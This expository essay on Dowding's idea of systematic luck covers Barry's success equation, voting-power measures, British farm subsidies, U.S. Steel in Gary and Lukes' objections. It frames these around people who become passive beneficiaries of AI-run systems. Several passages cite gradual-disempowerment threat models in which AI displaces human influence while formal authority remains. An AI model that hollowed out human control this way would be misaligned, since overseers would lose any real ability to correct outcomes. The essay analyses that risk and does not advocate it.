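# Systematic luck and humans as beneficiaries of AI-run systems

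## Success, luck and power as separate quantities

The political scientist Keith Dowding uses "systematic luck" to describe the position of people who regularly get what they want without acting, because of how their society is structured. The idea comes out of a long dispute about what power is and how to recognise it, and it may describe a kind of life that AI is making possible. For example, AI systems might invest a woman's savings, arrange her medical care, negotiate her rent and contest her parking fines. She would decide nothing, but nearly all of the results would please her. The results alone would not show whether she was powerful or had no power at all, though they could make her look powerful.

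This woman lives among AI-run systems, meaning institutions, markets or services in which AI systems make most of the decisions that matter. Such a world can arise without anyone planning it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firms that replace human managers with AI to avoid losing business, and then need still more AI to keep pace, until people are "passengers in an autonomous economy". The wider process is called gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It doesn't necessarily make people poor. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a milder version in which labour's share of national income drifts toward zero and people have less and less say in what the economy does, but still benefit from growth through shares, redistribution or a basic income. *How Could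 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows for a population that is large, prosperous and permanently without influence, though it points out that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. People could be comfortable whether or not they kept that control.

### Barry's equation

The vocabulary for telling them apart goes back to the political philosopher Brian Barry, who asked in a 1980 article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out Barry's definitions. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. It need not involve chance in the everyday sense: a person who is certain to get her way while doing nothing has as much luck as anyone can have. Decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. Add the two and the result is success, the probability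 that someone who does try gets the outcome she wants:

success = decisiveness + luck

Suppose a tenant wants a new boiler. Her landlord has a 0.6 probability of replacing the old one unprompted, and a letter from her would raise that to 0.75. Her luck is the 0.6 she has without writing, and her decisiveness is the 0.15 the letter adds. Even if she writes, most of her success comes from having a landlord who was already likely to replace the boiler.

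Barry defines power, which does not appear in the equation, as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one desires. An actor has more power if they would still be decisive against a wider range of unfavourable preferences held by others. A tenant whose lease guarantees a working boiler has more power than one whose lease does not, even if both landlords are equally kind and both tenants end up equally warm.

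In Barry's example, if Mexico's interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will more often like what happens in the region. Sharing a powerful neighbour's interests in this way makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful. Lukes and Haglund, who criticise the whole approach, add that such luck can run out, as it did for the Taliban once their interests no longer matched American ones.

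### Dowding's test and his two kinds of power

Dowding turned Barry's distinction into a test. The test varies what all the other actors want over every possibility, while keeping the actor and everything else about the actual world fixed. It then measures how probable it is, across all those worlds, that the actor gets what she wants if she acts. Luck and decisiveness change from one of these worlds to the next, but power does not, because it is a disposition. A person can be powerful while nobody opposes her, just as a glass is fragile while it sits safely on the shelf. In Mexico's case, the worlds in which Washington wants what Mexico wants get no special weight, and Mexico's power depends on what it could still bring about in the others.

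Dowding also distinguishes outcome power from social power. Outcome power is an actor's ability to bring about outcomes or help to bring them about. Social power is the ability to do this by deliberately changing other actors' incentives. In an interview with Zan Boag of *New Philosopher* magazine, Dowding treats social power as a subset of the general ability to do things, since one way to get something is to get other people to do it. Both kinds rest on resources, and Dowding lists the main ones: information that others lack, recognised authority, the means to make threats and offers, the means to change everyone's incentives at once (as a government does with a tax on salt), and reputation. A person's reputation can exceed their material resources. For example, a schoolchild who never gives way to a bully, even when hit repeatedly, may eventually be left alone because of a reputation for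 stubbornness.

Under these definitions, the woman with the well-run affairs has outcome power over her rent if she can overrule the system that negotiates it. She has social power over the provider if she can threaten to move her account elsewhere and the provider would mind losing it. She has these powers even if she never uses them. But if she can do neither, her good results are no evidence of power, however long they continue.

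### The same quantities in a vote

Success, luck and power are convenient to define exactly for votes, because the rules settle what each person can do and the cases can be counted. *Success versus decisiveness* (Laruelle, Valenciano and Martínez, 2004) starts with a voting rule, written as the collection *W* of all sets of yes-voters large enough to pass a proposal. It also assigns a probability *p*(*S*) to each possible set *S* of yes-voters. These probabilities capture how people are likely to vote and how far they tend to vote together.

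A voter *i* is successful when the result matches her vote. The probability of that, Ω, adds up the cases where she votes yes and the proposal passes and the cases where she votes no and it fails:

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{S:\ i\in S\in W} p(S) \;+\; \sum_{S:\ i\notin S\notin W} p(S)$$

She is decisive when, in addition, the result would have gone the other way had she alone voted differently. That probability, Φ, keeps only some of the same cases:

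$$\Phi_i = \sum_{\substack{S:\ i\in S\in W\\ S\setminus i\,\notin W}} p(S) \;+\; \sum_{\substack{S:\ i\notin S\notin W\\ S\cup i\,\in W}} p(S)$$

Whatever is left over is luck, Λ, the probability of being successful without being decisive. So the general version of Barry's equation holds for any voting rule and any pattern of voting:

$$\Omega_i = \Phi_i + \Lambda_i$$

Much of the literature on voting power treated success as another form of decisiveness, because one can be calculated from the other when every voter tosses a fair coin. With probability Φ, the other votes leave the outcome to a given voter, who is then decisive and wins. Otherwise the others have already settled the outcome, and her coin agrees with it half the time. Her probability of success, Ω, is therefore Φ + (1 − Φ)/2, which is equivalent to 2Ω = 1 + Φ. Lloyd Shapley and Pradeep Dubey published this relation in 1979,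 and two specialists still called the concepts virtually identical in 2004. Laruelle and colleagues proved that the relation holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally probable. When votes are correlated, it no longer holds in general, so how often someone wins doesn't reveal how often her vote mattered.

An average success rate can hide a difference between how often a voter gets her way when she wants change and when she opposes it. Imagine that three voters each decide by coin toss, and a proposal passes only if all three say yes. A voter gets her way one time in four when she supports the proposal and every time when she opposes it. Her decisiveness is one in four in both cases. Some people care more about keeping what they have and others about changing it, so a single figure for success can make a system look better than it is if it reliably helps people only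 to keep what they have.

### Three voters, in three stages

In Stage A, three people vote by simple majority, and each decides by tossing a fair coin. The eight possible voting patterns each have a probability of 0.125. The table lists them from the first voter's point of view, with a last column for the next stage.

| First voter | Second | Third | Result | First voter gets her way? | Is she decisive? | Probability, stage A | Probability, stage B |
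|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | passes | yes | no | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| yes | yes | no | passes | yes | yes | 0.125 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | passes | yes | yes | 0.125 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | fails | no | no | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| no | yes | yes | passes | no | no | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| no | yes | no | fails | yes | yes | 0.125 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | fails | yes | yes | 0.125 | 0 |
| no | no | no | fails | yes | no | 0.125 | 0.45 |

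When three people vote by majority rule and all eight voting patterns are equally likely, each voter gets her way in six of them, so her success is 0.75. In four of those six, the other two voters split and her vote decides the outcome, so her decisiveness is 0.5. The remaining 0.25 is luck, because in the last two patterns both of the others agree with her and her vote isn't needed.

Barry measures luck by what would happen if she did not try. If she stays at home and a coin breaks any tie, the other two both vote her way a quarter of the time. They split half the time, and the coin then favours her in half of those cases, so she gets what she wants with a probability of 0.5. By Barry's definitions, her luck is therefore 0.5 and her decisiveness 0.25, the reverse of the voting theorists' figures, for the same success of 0.75. Both calculations are correct, but Barry's compares voting with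 not voting, while the voting theorists' compares voting yes with voting no.

Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, gave separate names to ideas that the literature had treated as one. Someone has "action luck" when she acts and gets the matching result, though her action made no difference. She has "brute good luck" when she gets the result she wants without acting at all, like a sunbather into whose lap a seagull drops a diamond. They use "success" for results that match an action and "satisfaction" for results that match a desire. Barry used "success" for results that match desires, as people ordinarily do, and only that sense still applies to people who have stopped acting.

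**Stage B** replaces the second and third voters with two AI systems. The human still votes yes half the time, and the AIs match her 90% of the time, whichever way she votes. Because the AIs always vote alike, the four patterns in which the other two voters split now have a probability of zero. Her success rises to 0.9, but her decisiveness falls to 0 because she never has a split to settle, so all of her success is luck. Barry's way of counting gives the same result this time, because if she stays at home, the AIs carry the vote two to nil and she still gets what she wants 90% of the time. Each AI is decisive in the one vote out of ten that she loses.

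She can lack influence even though proposals nearly always pass when she votes yes and nearly always fail when she votes no. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) explains why with two examples. Two newspapers may always report the same scandals, but it does not follow that if one kept silent, the other would too. In the second example, a man called Jones prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the forecast predicts it, so rain dependably follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather. To find out what a vote does, one has to hold history fixed up to the moment of voting and change only the vote. If her vote is changed this way in stage B, the AIs still vote as they did before.

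That settles what her vote does, but whether her wishes affect the results depends on why the AIs agree with her, which the 90% figure doesn't show. If they agree because they track what she wants, different wishes would have brought different results. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, would count this as a separate kind of power, "elicitory" power, which works without intentional action.

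Most voters in large elections also have a decisiveness close to zero. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated, a week before the 2008 US presidential election, that a single vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding it in the states where a vote was most likely to matter, such as New Mexico and Virginia. Practically everyone who got the president they voted for was lucky in the voting theorists' sense. Ingham and Kolodny describe a case in which 2,000,001 white voters always outvote 1,000,000 black voters on white supremacy. No single voter on the winning or losing side is ever decisive, so a decisiveness of zero cannot by itself be what is wrong with anyone's situation.

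The human in stage B still has power. Dowding's test of power is what she could do if the others wanted something else. The two AIs could both favour a proposal, both oppose it, or split in either of two ways, and her vote decides when they split. If the four combinations count equally, she gets her way in three-quarters of the cases where she votes, just as in stage A. A person with no vote would get her way in half of them, by coincidence. *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters* (Klößner and Schmidtchen, 2013) bases one of its measures of power on this gap between a voter's success and that of a "dummy" whose vote has no effect. By that measure she has as much power as in stage A, though she has no occasion to use it.

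In **Stage C**, she no longer has a vote. The two AIs decide between themselves, still always agree, and still match what she wants 90% of the time, so her success remains 0.9. But she now has no power, because however the AIs might split, she could not affect the outcome. In van den Brink and Steffen's terms, her action luck has become brute good luck of the same size, and she would have no particular reason to notice the change.

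The 90% was chosen to produce this result, but people without a vote can do well for ordinary reasons. Klößner and Schmidtchen show that even voters who decide independently will usually agree more often than if they tossed coins, because some proposals appeal to nearly everybody and others to almost nobody. Suppose half of all proposals appeal to nine people in ten and the other half to one in ten, and three people vote on them by majority. Each voter gets her way 91% of the time. A bystander with the same range of tastes but no vote gets her way about 88% of the time, so having a vote adds about three percentage points. The same paper finds that a change in the voting rule can make a player less decisive but more successful. This also happens in the step from stage A to stage B, where the human loses all of her decisiveness and gains 15 points of success. Someone who cared only about results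 would accept that trade, and would then be indifferent to the step from B to C.

No record of outcomes can separate the last two stages. Over a thousand decisions the human would get what she wanted about 900 times in either, and a longer record would only bring the two success rates closer together. The stages differ when the AIs' voting changes. If, say, one AI is replaced and the pair start voting independently and at random, her success falls to 0.75 if she has a vote and 0.5 if she doesn't (a coin again breaks ties). If instead the AIs vote together and match her preference only 10% of the time, her success is 0.1 in both stages, because the power she keeps in stage B lets her overcome one opponent but not two.

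How much her vote matters depends on whether the two AIs could ever disagree, which makes Dowding's test harder to apply. The test counts a split as possible because the AIs' preferences might differ. If both systems are copies of one model, with the same training and instructions, a split may be so unlikely that her vote has little practical effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns of a similar problem on a larger scale, in which formal authority persists after effective influence has disappeared. Assessing the contented woman's power would therefore mean looking at her contracts, rather than her rent or portfolio, to see what she is entitled to change, and then finding out whether anything would happen if she tried.

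## Dowding's idea of systematic luck

In *Rational Choice and Political Power*, Dowding (1991) argued that many groups with a reputation for power are merely lucky, because of systematic features of the society they live in. Groups such as farmers or business owners look powerful because they seem to do well whichever party governs, but Dowding wanted to know what they could change if they tried.

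Groups with systematic luck get what they want without acting, "because of the way society is structured". Lukes and Haglund quote this definition at length before attacking it. The luck comes with certain positions in the social structure, and people have it for as long as they hold one.

### Luck that comes with a position

Dowding concedes that "systematic luck" sounds odd, since people usually call something lucky when nobody could have predicted it. He means a kind of luck "closer to fortune or destiny than to simple chance". A farmer whose wheat gets rain at exactly the right moment benefits by chance, and next year the rain may suit her neighbour better. But if the government guarantees the price of wheat, every wheat farmer gains every year. Even if she inherited her farm by chance, she gets the guaranteed price because she owns it. If she sells the farm, the buyer gets the guarantee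 instead. Anyone who knows the law and the land register can predict who will benefit, without knowing how hard any of them tried.

In his interview with Boag, Dowding gives another reason to distinguish luck from chance. One person wins $1,000 at odds of ten million to one, and another wins $1 million at odds of a thousand to one. Most people would call the second person luckier, even though that win was far more probable, so luck must depend partly on how much someone gains. This is true, but it doesn't show that luck can exist without chance, because both people won their money in a draw. The guaranteed price is a better argument for systematic luck because it involves no draw.

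A systematically lucky group can also have power. Dowding told Boag that such people tend to get things without having to use their resources, "even if they have the resources". A group is *merely* lucky only if it has no resources to use. Calling a group systematically lucky therefore explains how it usually gets its way, but not what it could do if that failed.

Dowding drew the idea from two sources. One was the study of voting power, where some people always seem to win. In a village where 60 people agree on every question and the other 40 always want the opposite, the 60 win every vote, even though each villager has only one vote. If one of the 60 changed her mind about everything, she would lose every time, though she would still have one vote. Dowding accepts that one might call the majority powerful as a group, but he considers its individual members lucky to share their preferences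 with so many other people.

### British farmers after the war

The other direction was a puzzle about British politics. After the Second World War, farmers made up about 2 per cent of voters, and they weren't concentrated in the marginal seats that parties work hardest to win. Yet both Conservative and Labour governments often did what farmers wanted. One explanation in the literature was that the country needed a secure supply of food, so farmers and the government wanted much the same thing. Dowding took this to mean the farmers were lucky.

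On this account, ministers acted for their own reasons. They also had public support. When Mass-Observation, a British social research project, asked its volunteers about post-war problems in 1942, many wanted the state to keep supporting agriculture, and this support was stronger in towns than in the countryside. After the war, the government guaranteed farmers' prices. History Today's *Ploughing Postwar Britain* describes a system that favoured producers at the expense of consumers and lasted until Britain joined the European Economic Community in the 1970s. The system also required farmers to become more efficient and rewarded them for the amount of food they grew. These conditions fit Dowding's explanation well, because the state paid farmers to produce the food it wanted, and their incomes benefited as a result. Farmers received the same guaranteed price whether or not they lobbied their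 MPs.

But farmers were more active than this suggests. The National Farmers' Union (NFU) dates from 1908, and Cox, Lowe and Winter, in *The Origins and Early Development of the National Farmers' Union*, describe how it built its credibility and used the First World War to extend its claim to speak for agriculture. The Agriculture Act of 1947 also obliged ministers to consult farmers' representatives when reviewing prices. Farmers as a group were therefore trying to influence prices through the officials who negotiated with the government every year, even if most individual farmers were not. The negotiations may have raised prices a good deal, or ministers may have been ready to pay nearly as much anyway. Nobody can tell which from the prices alone, because farmers would have been content either way.

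### Capitalists under competitive elections

Dowding's most disputed case is the owners of capital in a democracy. He builds on the work of the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who asked why elected socialist parties never replaced capitalism with socialism. Part of the answer is that a government that began the change would face an election long before people benefited from it. Owners who expected to lose their firms would stop investing in them, each to protect their own money. Jobs and wages would then fall, and voters would probably remove the government before conditions improved. Politicians expect this, so they don't attempt the change.

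The people who act in this account are politicians who want to be re-elected and voters who care about their incomes over the next few years. Capitalists gain without having to hold a meeting or make a threat, because they keep their property and the system that makes it profitable. Dowding told Boag that finance capitalists can intervene but mostly don't need to be on the phone, since society already runs as they would like. He says much the same about property developers, who often get their way in local politics because most residents also want growth, or at least put up with it.

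In the passage that Lukes and Haglund quote, Dowding writes that capitalists have no need to intervene partly because they are lucky and partly because politicians may be afraid that they *would* intervene. The second reason describes power, even by his own definitions. A politician who fears a campaign by business is responding to what business could do, and business has that ability even if it never runs the campaign. So Dowding's capitalists are probably both lucky and powerful, and we would need evidence to tell how much they owe to each.

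Barry, whose definitions Dowding had borrowed, thought this attributed too much to luck. Dowding defended the idea in *Resources, power and systematic luck* (2003), arguing that his definitions produced fewer anomalies than Barry's and gave a better basis for empirical research. Barry replied in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003) that capitalists collectively do have power over governments, and that one can deny this only by arbitrarily restricting the concept of power. They disagreed mainly about what counts as power. Both accepted that governments regularly do what suits capitalists without orders from them.

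### U.S. Steel and the air in Gary

U.S. Steel was by far the largest employer in Gary, Indiana, and its mills polluted the air. East Chicago, a steel town next door, passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. The political scientist Matthew Crenson thought Gary took so long because the company's reputation for power had kept the subject out of local politics. Dowding offered another explanation, in which the residents could have stayed silent even if nobody had tried to silence them.

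Clean air reaches everyone in a town, including people who did nothing to get it. That gives each resident a reason to leave the campaigning to others. Mancur Olson, the economist on whose work Dowding had written his doctoral thesis, analysed this kind of collective action problem. In a common version of the argument, a person joins in only if

$$B \times P + D > C$$

where *B* is what success would be worth to her, *P* is the probability that her own effort decides the matter, *D* is any satisfaction she gets from taking part, and *C* is what taking part costs her. Suppose that clean air is worth $2,000 to each of 100,000 residents, that an evening of campaigning costs each of them the equivalent of $20, and that one person's evening has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference. The expected gain to her from going is 20 cents. Unless she enjoys the meeting, she stays at home. If everyone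 went and the campaign succeeded, the town would gain $200 million for a cost of $2 million, but everyone faces the same sum and everyone stays at home.

Gary also had a second problem, which would have remained even if the first had been solved. Residents may well have believed that strict rules would cost them jobs, since a steel company can expand in towns with laxer rules. Dowding argued that they needed pollution controls across the United States, so that no town would lose jobs by being clean. If American steelmakers then lost business to foreign competitors, the controls would have to be worldwide. At each wider level, the people who would gain are more numerous and harder to organise.

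So U.S. Steel went on making steel in the cheapest way, residents went on with their lives, and city officials heard few complaints. The company saved the cost of cleaning up. On Dowding's account, it didn't have to lobby anyone, because the people who might have opposed it could not easily organise. Their difficulty was predictable, because in a society with large cities and large companies, it is usually harder for thousands of residents to act together than for one firm to act.

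Dowding attributes the thirteen-year gap between the two cities to ordinary luck, since nobody could have predicted it from the structure of American society. East Chicago happened to have an unusually able lawyer in its public attorney's office who could have earned much more in private practice. The man who eventually took up the cause in Gary was persistent, was looking for an issue, and had a respiratory disease. U.S. Steel was systematically lucky that its opponents faced a collective action problem, but it was also lucky in the ordinary sense that Gary took so long to produce someone willing to solve it.

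Crenson could still be right. Residents could have faced a collective action problem and also been afraid of the company, and the fear would have made the problem worse by giving each of them another reason not to speak up. A company that can credibly threaten to take its jobs elsewhere has power over a town, even if it never makes the threat. But Dowding's account shows that residents could have stayed silent even if they weren't afraid and the company had no power over them, so their silence alone is poor evidence that U.S. Steel dominated the city.

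### The blame fallacy

Dowding warns against what he calls the blame fallacy, the mistake of assuming that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them from getting what they want. He says this is sometimes true, but powerlessness alone does not prove it.

Dowding had this idea before he had a theory of luck. In his *Introduction to the New Edition* (2019), he recalls that the book grew out of one paragraph in his thesis, an aside suggesting that collective action problems could explain why people often seem powerless. People could be powerless "all of their own", as he puts it, so there was no need to assume hidden opponents or an ideology that misled them.

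This set him against both sides in the debate over who ran American cities. Pluralists saw different groups winning different open disputes and concluded that power was widely spread. Their radical critics replied that the powerful could keep disputes from breaking out. *Rational choice and community power structures* (1995), which Dowding wrote with colleagues, argues that both sides misread power because they ignored collective action problems. If a town has no dispute about air quality, its residents may be satisfied, someone may be suppressing them, or they may be dissatisfied but unable to organise.

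Lukes and Haglund point out that "responsibility fallacy" would be a better name, because people can make the same mistake about credit. A landlord whose tenants are all happy may have done nothing to make them so. Similarly, a group that always benefits has not necessarily arranged the benefits.

Dowding told Boag that privilege can persist because people act to preserve it or because it reproduces itself without anyone intending it, and that ending it takes a different kind of intervention in each case. If U.S. Steel had been bribing Gary's councillors, prosecuting them might have made it possible to pass a law. If the problem was that residents couldn't organise, prosecutions would have achieved nothing. The residents would have needed someone to organise them, or a national law that made local organising unnecessary.

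### What happens when someone challenges the lucky

Dowding distinguishes the powerful from the merely lucky by arguing that only the powerful can respond when someone challenges their interests. Both may get what they want in normal times, so the difference shows only when such a challenge occurs.

To count as a response, a group's action has to make a difference compared with what would have happened if the group had kept quiet. Protest alone isn't enough, since almost anyone can complain. A response can make some difference without making enough, so the criterion will often measure how much power a group has rather than give a yes or no answer. The criterion also requires a real challenge to respond to. Farmers in the 1950s faced nothing like one, so their good prices are weak evidence of their strength.

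Their successors have faced several. From 1973 the European Community's common agricultural policy took over protecting them, which left British chancellors with little control over their payments. In 2015 British farmers received slightly more than £3 billion. James Meek pointed out in the London Review of Books (2016), just before the referendum on leaving the European Union, that leaving would make this money part of the national budget, where a government could keep, cut or abolish it. In the 1980s David Lange's Labour government had abolished farm subsidies in New Zealand, a country that depended heavily on farm exports. Many British farmers still supported leaving.

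According to Martin and Bowen, the responsible minister promised to keep farm subsidies at the European level until the election then due in 2022. The government later phased out the old payments in England, which had depended mainly on how much land a farmer held, and moved much of the money into schemes that pay for environmental work. Farmers kept a large share of public support, but on terms that suited the government's new aims for the countryside.

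### The inheritance tax dispute

A more direct challenge came in October 2024, when Rachel Reeves, the Labour chancellor, announced a limit on inheritance tax relief for farms. Since 1992 families had been able to pass on most working farms tax-free, whatever their value. This was a very pure case of systematic luck, because a family got the relief by owning a farm when somebody died. Under the new rules, from April 2026 only the first £1 million of farm and business property would be fully exempt. The rest would be taxed at an effective rate of 20 per cent, half the usual 40.

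Thousands of farmers demonstrated in central London that November, and they kept protesting, often with tractors, through the following year. The government kept its threshold for about a year. Then in November 2025 it agreed that a widow or widower could inherit the unused part of a spouse's allowance. In December, after several rural Labour MPs withheld their support in a Commons vote, it raised the allowance from £1 million to £2.5 million per person, so a couple could pass on £5 million of farm property tax-free.

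The effect depended heavily on the size of the farm. The table shows the tax on a farm with one owner and one allowance, ignoring other exemptions an estate may have.

| Value of the farm | Tax before the change | Tax under the 2024 plan | Tax under the rules of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | nil | £200,000 | nil |
| £3 million | nil | £400,000 | £100,000 |
| £10 million | nil | £1.8 million | £1.5 million |

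The owner of a £2 million farm got back everything the plan would have taken, while the owner of a £10 million farm got back a sixth. The tax bill now also depends on who owns what within a family. According to FarmingUK's *Farming couples warned over costly inheritance tax surprises* (2026), couples with £6 million farms could face very different bills depending on which partner holds the land and the business assets.

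The cut took effect in April 2026, but Horne (2026) reports in *How to prepare for claims in wake of lower IHT reliefs* that the tax authority had already been taking a closer interest in claims. A change of prime minister that summer gave farmers another chance, because Andy Burnham had once said that the tax "needs looking at again". Jones (2026) describes in *Farmers to Burnham* how farmers and rural businesses reminded him of this in July. Farm leaders pressed him again in August, and by September the Conservatives were also pushing him to scrap the changes. In October, Dunn (2026) reported in *Northern Ireland farmers fearful of IHT impact* that almost nine in ten farming families in Northern Ireland were under more stress because of the tax. The Budget of 28 October froze fuel duty, but FarmingUK's *Farm inheritance tax stays as budget offers relief on fuel* (2026) reported that the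 new chancellor, John Healey, kept the inheritance tax changes.

By Dowding's criterion, British farmers are not merely lucky, because they responded to a challenge and the government changed its plan. Their pressure very probably mattered, since ministers had defended the £1 million figure for a year and gave way when their own rural MPs were wavering. But the protests may not deserve all the credit, because ministers might have decided for themselves that the figure was too low. Labour had won a lot of rural seats in 2024, which gave farmers' votes and their neighbours' sympathy more weight than they had in the post-war years that puzzled Dowding.

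But the farmers had only enough power to reduce the tax, not to prevent it, and they won least for the largest estates, where the government had the most revenue to lose. Before 2024 they had full relief without having to campaign for it, and two years of campaigning restored only part of it. The difference shows roughly how much of their earlier relief had depended on governments being content to leave it alone.

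The farmers were also fairly well placed to fight. The NFU already had members, staff and a century of experience in dealing with ministers, so they didn't have to solve their collective action problem from scratch, whereas the residents of Gary did. It is harder to say how the farmers' grandparents would have managed in the 1950s. The union may already have been strong enough to defend the guaranteed prices against a hostile government, but the government at the time wasn't hostile.

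## The objection that systematic luck is unnoticed power

Steven Lukes, a sociologist at New York University, thinks much of what Dowding calls luck is really power. He made his name by arguing that power has three dimensions. People can use it to win an open dispute, keep a dispute off the agenda, or shape what others want so that they have no complaint. Dowding has said that his 1991 book began as a criticism of this account.

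Lukes and Haglund also warn against something like the blame fallacy, which they call the paranoid fallacy, and they accept that a researcher has to show that power is present. But they object to defining power narrowly as deliberately changing other people's incentives, because a researcher who finds that nobody did this then puts the outcome down to luck and stops asking questions.

### What the word "luck" explains

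Dictionaries define luck as chance or fortune, neither of which explains why British wheat farmers did well after the war. Lukes and Haglund remark that chance, destiny, fate and God are all ways of declining to explain something. They also accuse Dowding of a double standard, since he rejects the idea of structural power because it explains nothing, and luck seems to explain no more.

The objectors are right that the word "luck" doesn't explain success. In the equation for success, luck is whatever remains after subtracting decisiveness, and a remainder can't cause anything. The wheat farmer's income came from the price guarantee. But Dowding did describe mechanisms of this kind, and calling the farmer lucky adds that these mechanisms worked without her help. Similarly, a report that a patient recovered without treatment doesn't explain the recovery, but it does rule out treatment as the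 cause.

Dowding's theory doesn't make researchers choose between luck and power, but in practice a researcher who looks for power and misses it will record luck by default. The reliability of a finding of luck therefore depends on how well the researcher searched for power.

### Who keeps an advantage going

Lukes and Haglund argue that chance can't explain why some groups' interests match outcomes year after year. Similarly, one lottery win needs no explanation beyond the draw, but people would suspect cheating if the same person won every week. Lukes and Haglund conclude that the match lasts because unequal power keeps reproducing itself.

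Dowding agrees that a lasting advantage needs a lasting cause, which is why he calls this kind of luck systematic. But the cause doesn't have to be power held by the people who benefit. A scientist who grew up in Leeds can publish in her native language, while a colleague in Jakarta has to spend years learning English first. The Leeds scientist's advantage lasts because students in Jakarta, Seoul and São Paulo keep learning English to reach readers who have done the same. She does nothing to maintain this and could hardly stop it if she wanted to.

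Lukes and Haglund give better examples, in which powerful people create or worsen the collective action problems that Dowding treats as the bad luck of the powerless. American workers who try to form a union risk losing their jobs, and employers who break the law face only mild penalties. A large company can also prolong a dispute until the workers run out of money. In the American South, racism kept white strikers from joining black workers against mining companies, and it would have helped the companies even if they had done nothing to encourage it. People may also misjudge who gains from a policy. Republicans often presented the repeal of the federal estate tax as help for struggling small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny share of the assets taxed.

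In each of these cases, a researcher who recorded only that people had failed to organise would miss part of the explanation. The cases don't show that this is true of every group that fails to organise, and Lukes and Haglund don't say it is.

Dowding replies mainly by distinguishing privilege that people act to preserve from privilege that reproduces itself, because the two call for different remedies. If workers stay out of a union because they fear dismissal, the remedy is penalties large enough to deter employers. If they stay out because each hopes that the others will pay the dues, heavier penalties for employers won't help, but automatic membership might. In the case of the scientist in Leeds, there is nobody to penalise, and the best way to help her colleague in Jakarta is probably to pay for good translation.

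This reply is convincing but incomplete. "Reproduction" covers both a company that sacks organisers and a student who buys an English textbook, and a reformer who treated them alike would waste a lot of effort. But the reply also commits Dowding to finding out how each advantage persists, which he can't do by defining luck.

### Power used long ago

English spread because Britain had an empire, the United States became the richest country in the world, and people in both used power in ways that gave others reasons to learn the language. Lukes and Haglund think Dowding misses this because he looks at society one moment at a time. At any one moment, it may seem arbitrary that some people occupy good positions and others bad ones, but over a longer period one can see people creating those positions and fighting over them.

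They illustrate the point with John Gaventa's study of mine owners and miners in an Appalachian valley. The conflict began in the open. People who win such conflicts can then control which issues come up, and may eventually be able to count on the losers' compliance without any visible dispute. A visitor who arrived late in this process would find quiet miners and no one giving orders, and might easily call the owners lucky.

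A group can even try to become systematically lucky. Hindmoor and McGeechan (2013), in *Luck, Systematic Luck and Business Power*, ask whether business is "lucky all the way down" or "trying hard to get what it wants without trying". The second is possible. An industry could spend ten years persuading officials and voters that whatever benefits it also benefits the country, and then stop. If the belief lasted, the industry would regularly get what it wanted without acting. It would then meet Dowding's definition of systematic luck, even though its own efforts had produced that luck.

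History of this kind can show how an inequality arose and who might owe compensation for it, but it doesn't show what anyone can do now. If the miners organise again, the present owner's chances of defeating them depend on his money, his lawyers and his friends in government. His grandfather's victories help him only if they left him some of these.

It would be more revealing to know whether the firms have to work to keep their advantage. If every firm in the industry stopped campaigning and they lost their privileges within five years, the firms would have been exercising power all along, with long pauses. If the privileges survived for decades without any effort from the firms, they would have become luck, whatever their origin.

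### Power that nobody means to use

Dowding defines social power as deliberate, and Lukes and Haglund think this excludes too much. An official who follows a routine procedure can ruin someone she has never heard of. Investors who move their money can put strangers out of work, or give them jobs, without thinking about either effect. A judge who declares a company bankrupt is using power, although her own wants are not supposed to affect the decision.

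People can also exercise power by doing nothing. Lukes and Haglund give the example of the United States under George W. Bush, which showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. But they count a failure to act as power only if the actor could have acted and could reasonably be held responsible for not doing so. They summarize their argument by describing the powerful as "capable and responsible for affecting" other people's interests, so even their broad view of power leaves out anyone who benefits but has no capacity to affect anything. Dowding would mostly agree with them that someone who could act but doesn't bother is powerful.

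The two sides disagree more sharply about prejudice. Suppose people trust a male mechanic over a female engineer purely because he is a man. Dowding considers this the mechanic's luck, which he might use as a source of power. Lukes argues that people who perpetuate a prejudice exercise power even if they do so without intention or strategy. Dowding replied in 2021 that prejudice becomes part of an exercise of power when someone uses it to create an advantage. He said people who repeat it unthinkingly may deserve blame but don't necessarily have power over its victims. He worried that calling all prejudice power would leave out the victims' ability to fight back.

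Dowding's answer works well for the mechanic, who may not know that anyone preferred his opinion. It is less satisfying for men as a group. But Dowding already accepts that one might call a village majority powerful while calling each of its members lucky, and he could say the same of men.

### Shoppers, voters and investors

Suppose a bakery's customers gradually stop buying rye bread because each of them prefers something else for lunch. They haven't held a meeting or threatened the baker, but the baker stops making rye, and an economist might say that consumers have power over producers. Now suppose that a government raises taxes on profits. Investors gradually move their money abroad, also without holding a meeting, and the government cuts the tax again.

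In a 2002 article, Barry argued that any analysis that gives voters power over politicians and consumers power over producers must also give the owners of capital power over governments. So any good reason to deny that capitalists have this power would be an equally good reason to deny that voters and consumers have power.

Dowding accepted that voters collectively have power over governments. Barry found this ironic because he thought the power of voters was much more doubtful than that of consumers or capitalists. He concluded that the standard defence of Western economies, which holds that consumers and voters have power but capitalists do not, was an ideology that protected the people who benefited most from the system.

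Dowding could answer that an election is a procedure for combining votes into a decision about who governs, while nobody designed investment to decide tax policy. That would distinguish investors from voters, but it would also distinguish shoppers from voters, so Dowding would have to give up the idea that consumers have power over producers. He could do so consistently, though few people who deny that capitalists have power would want to.

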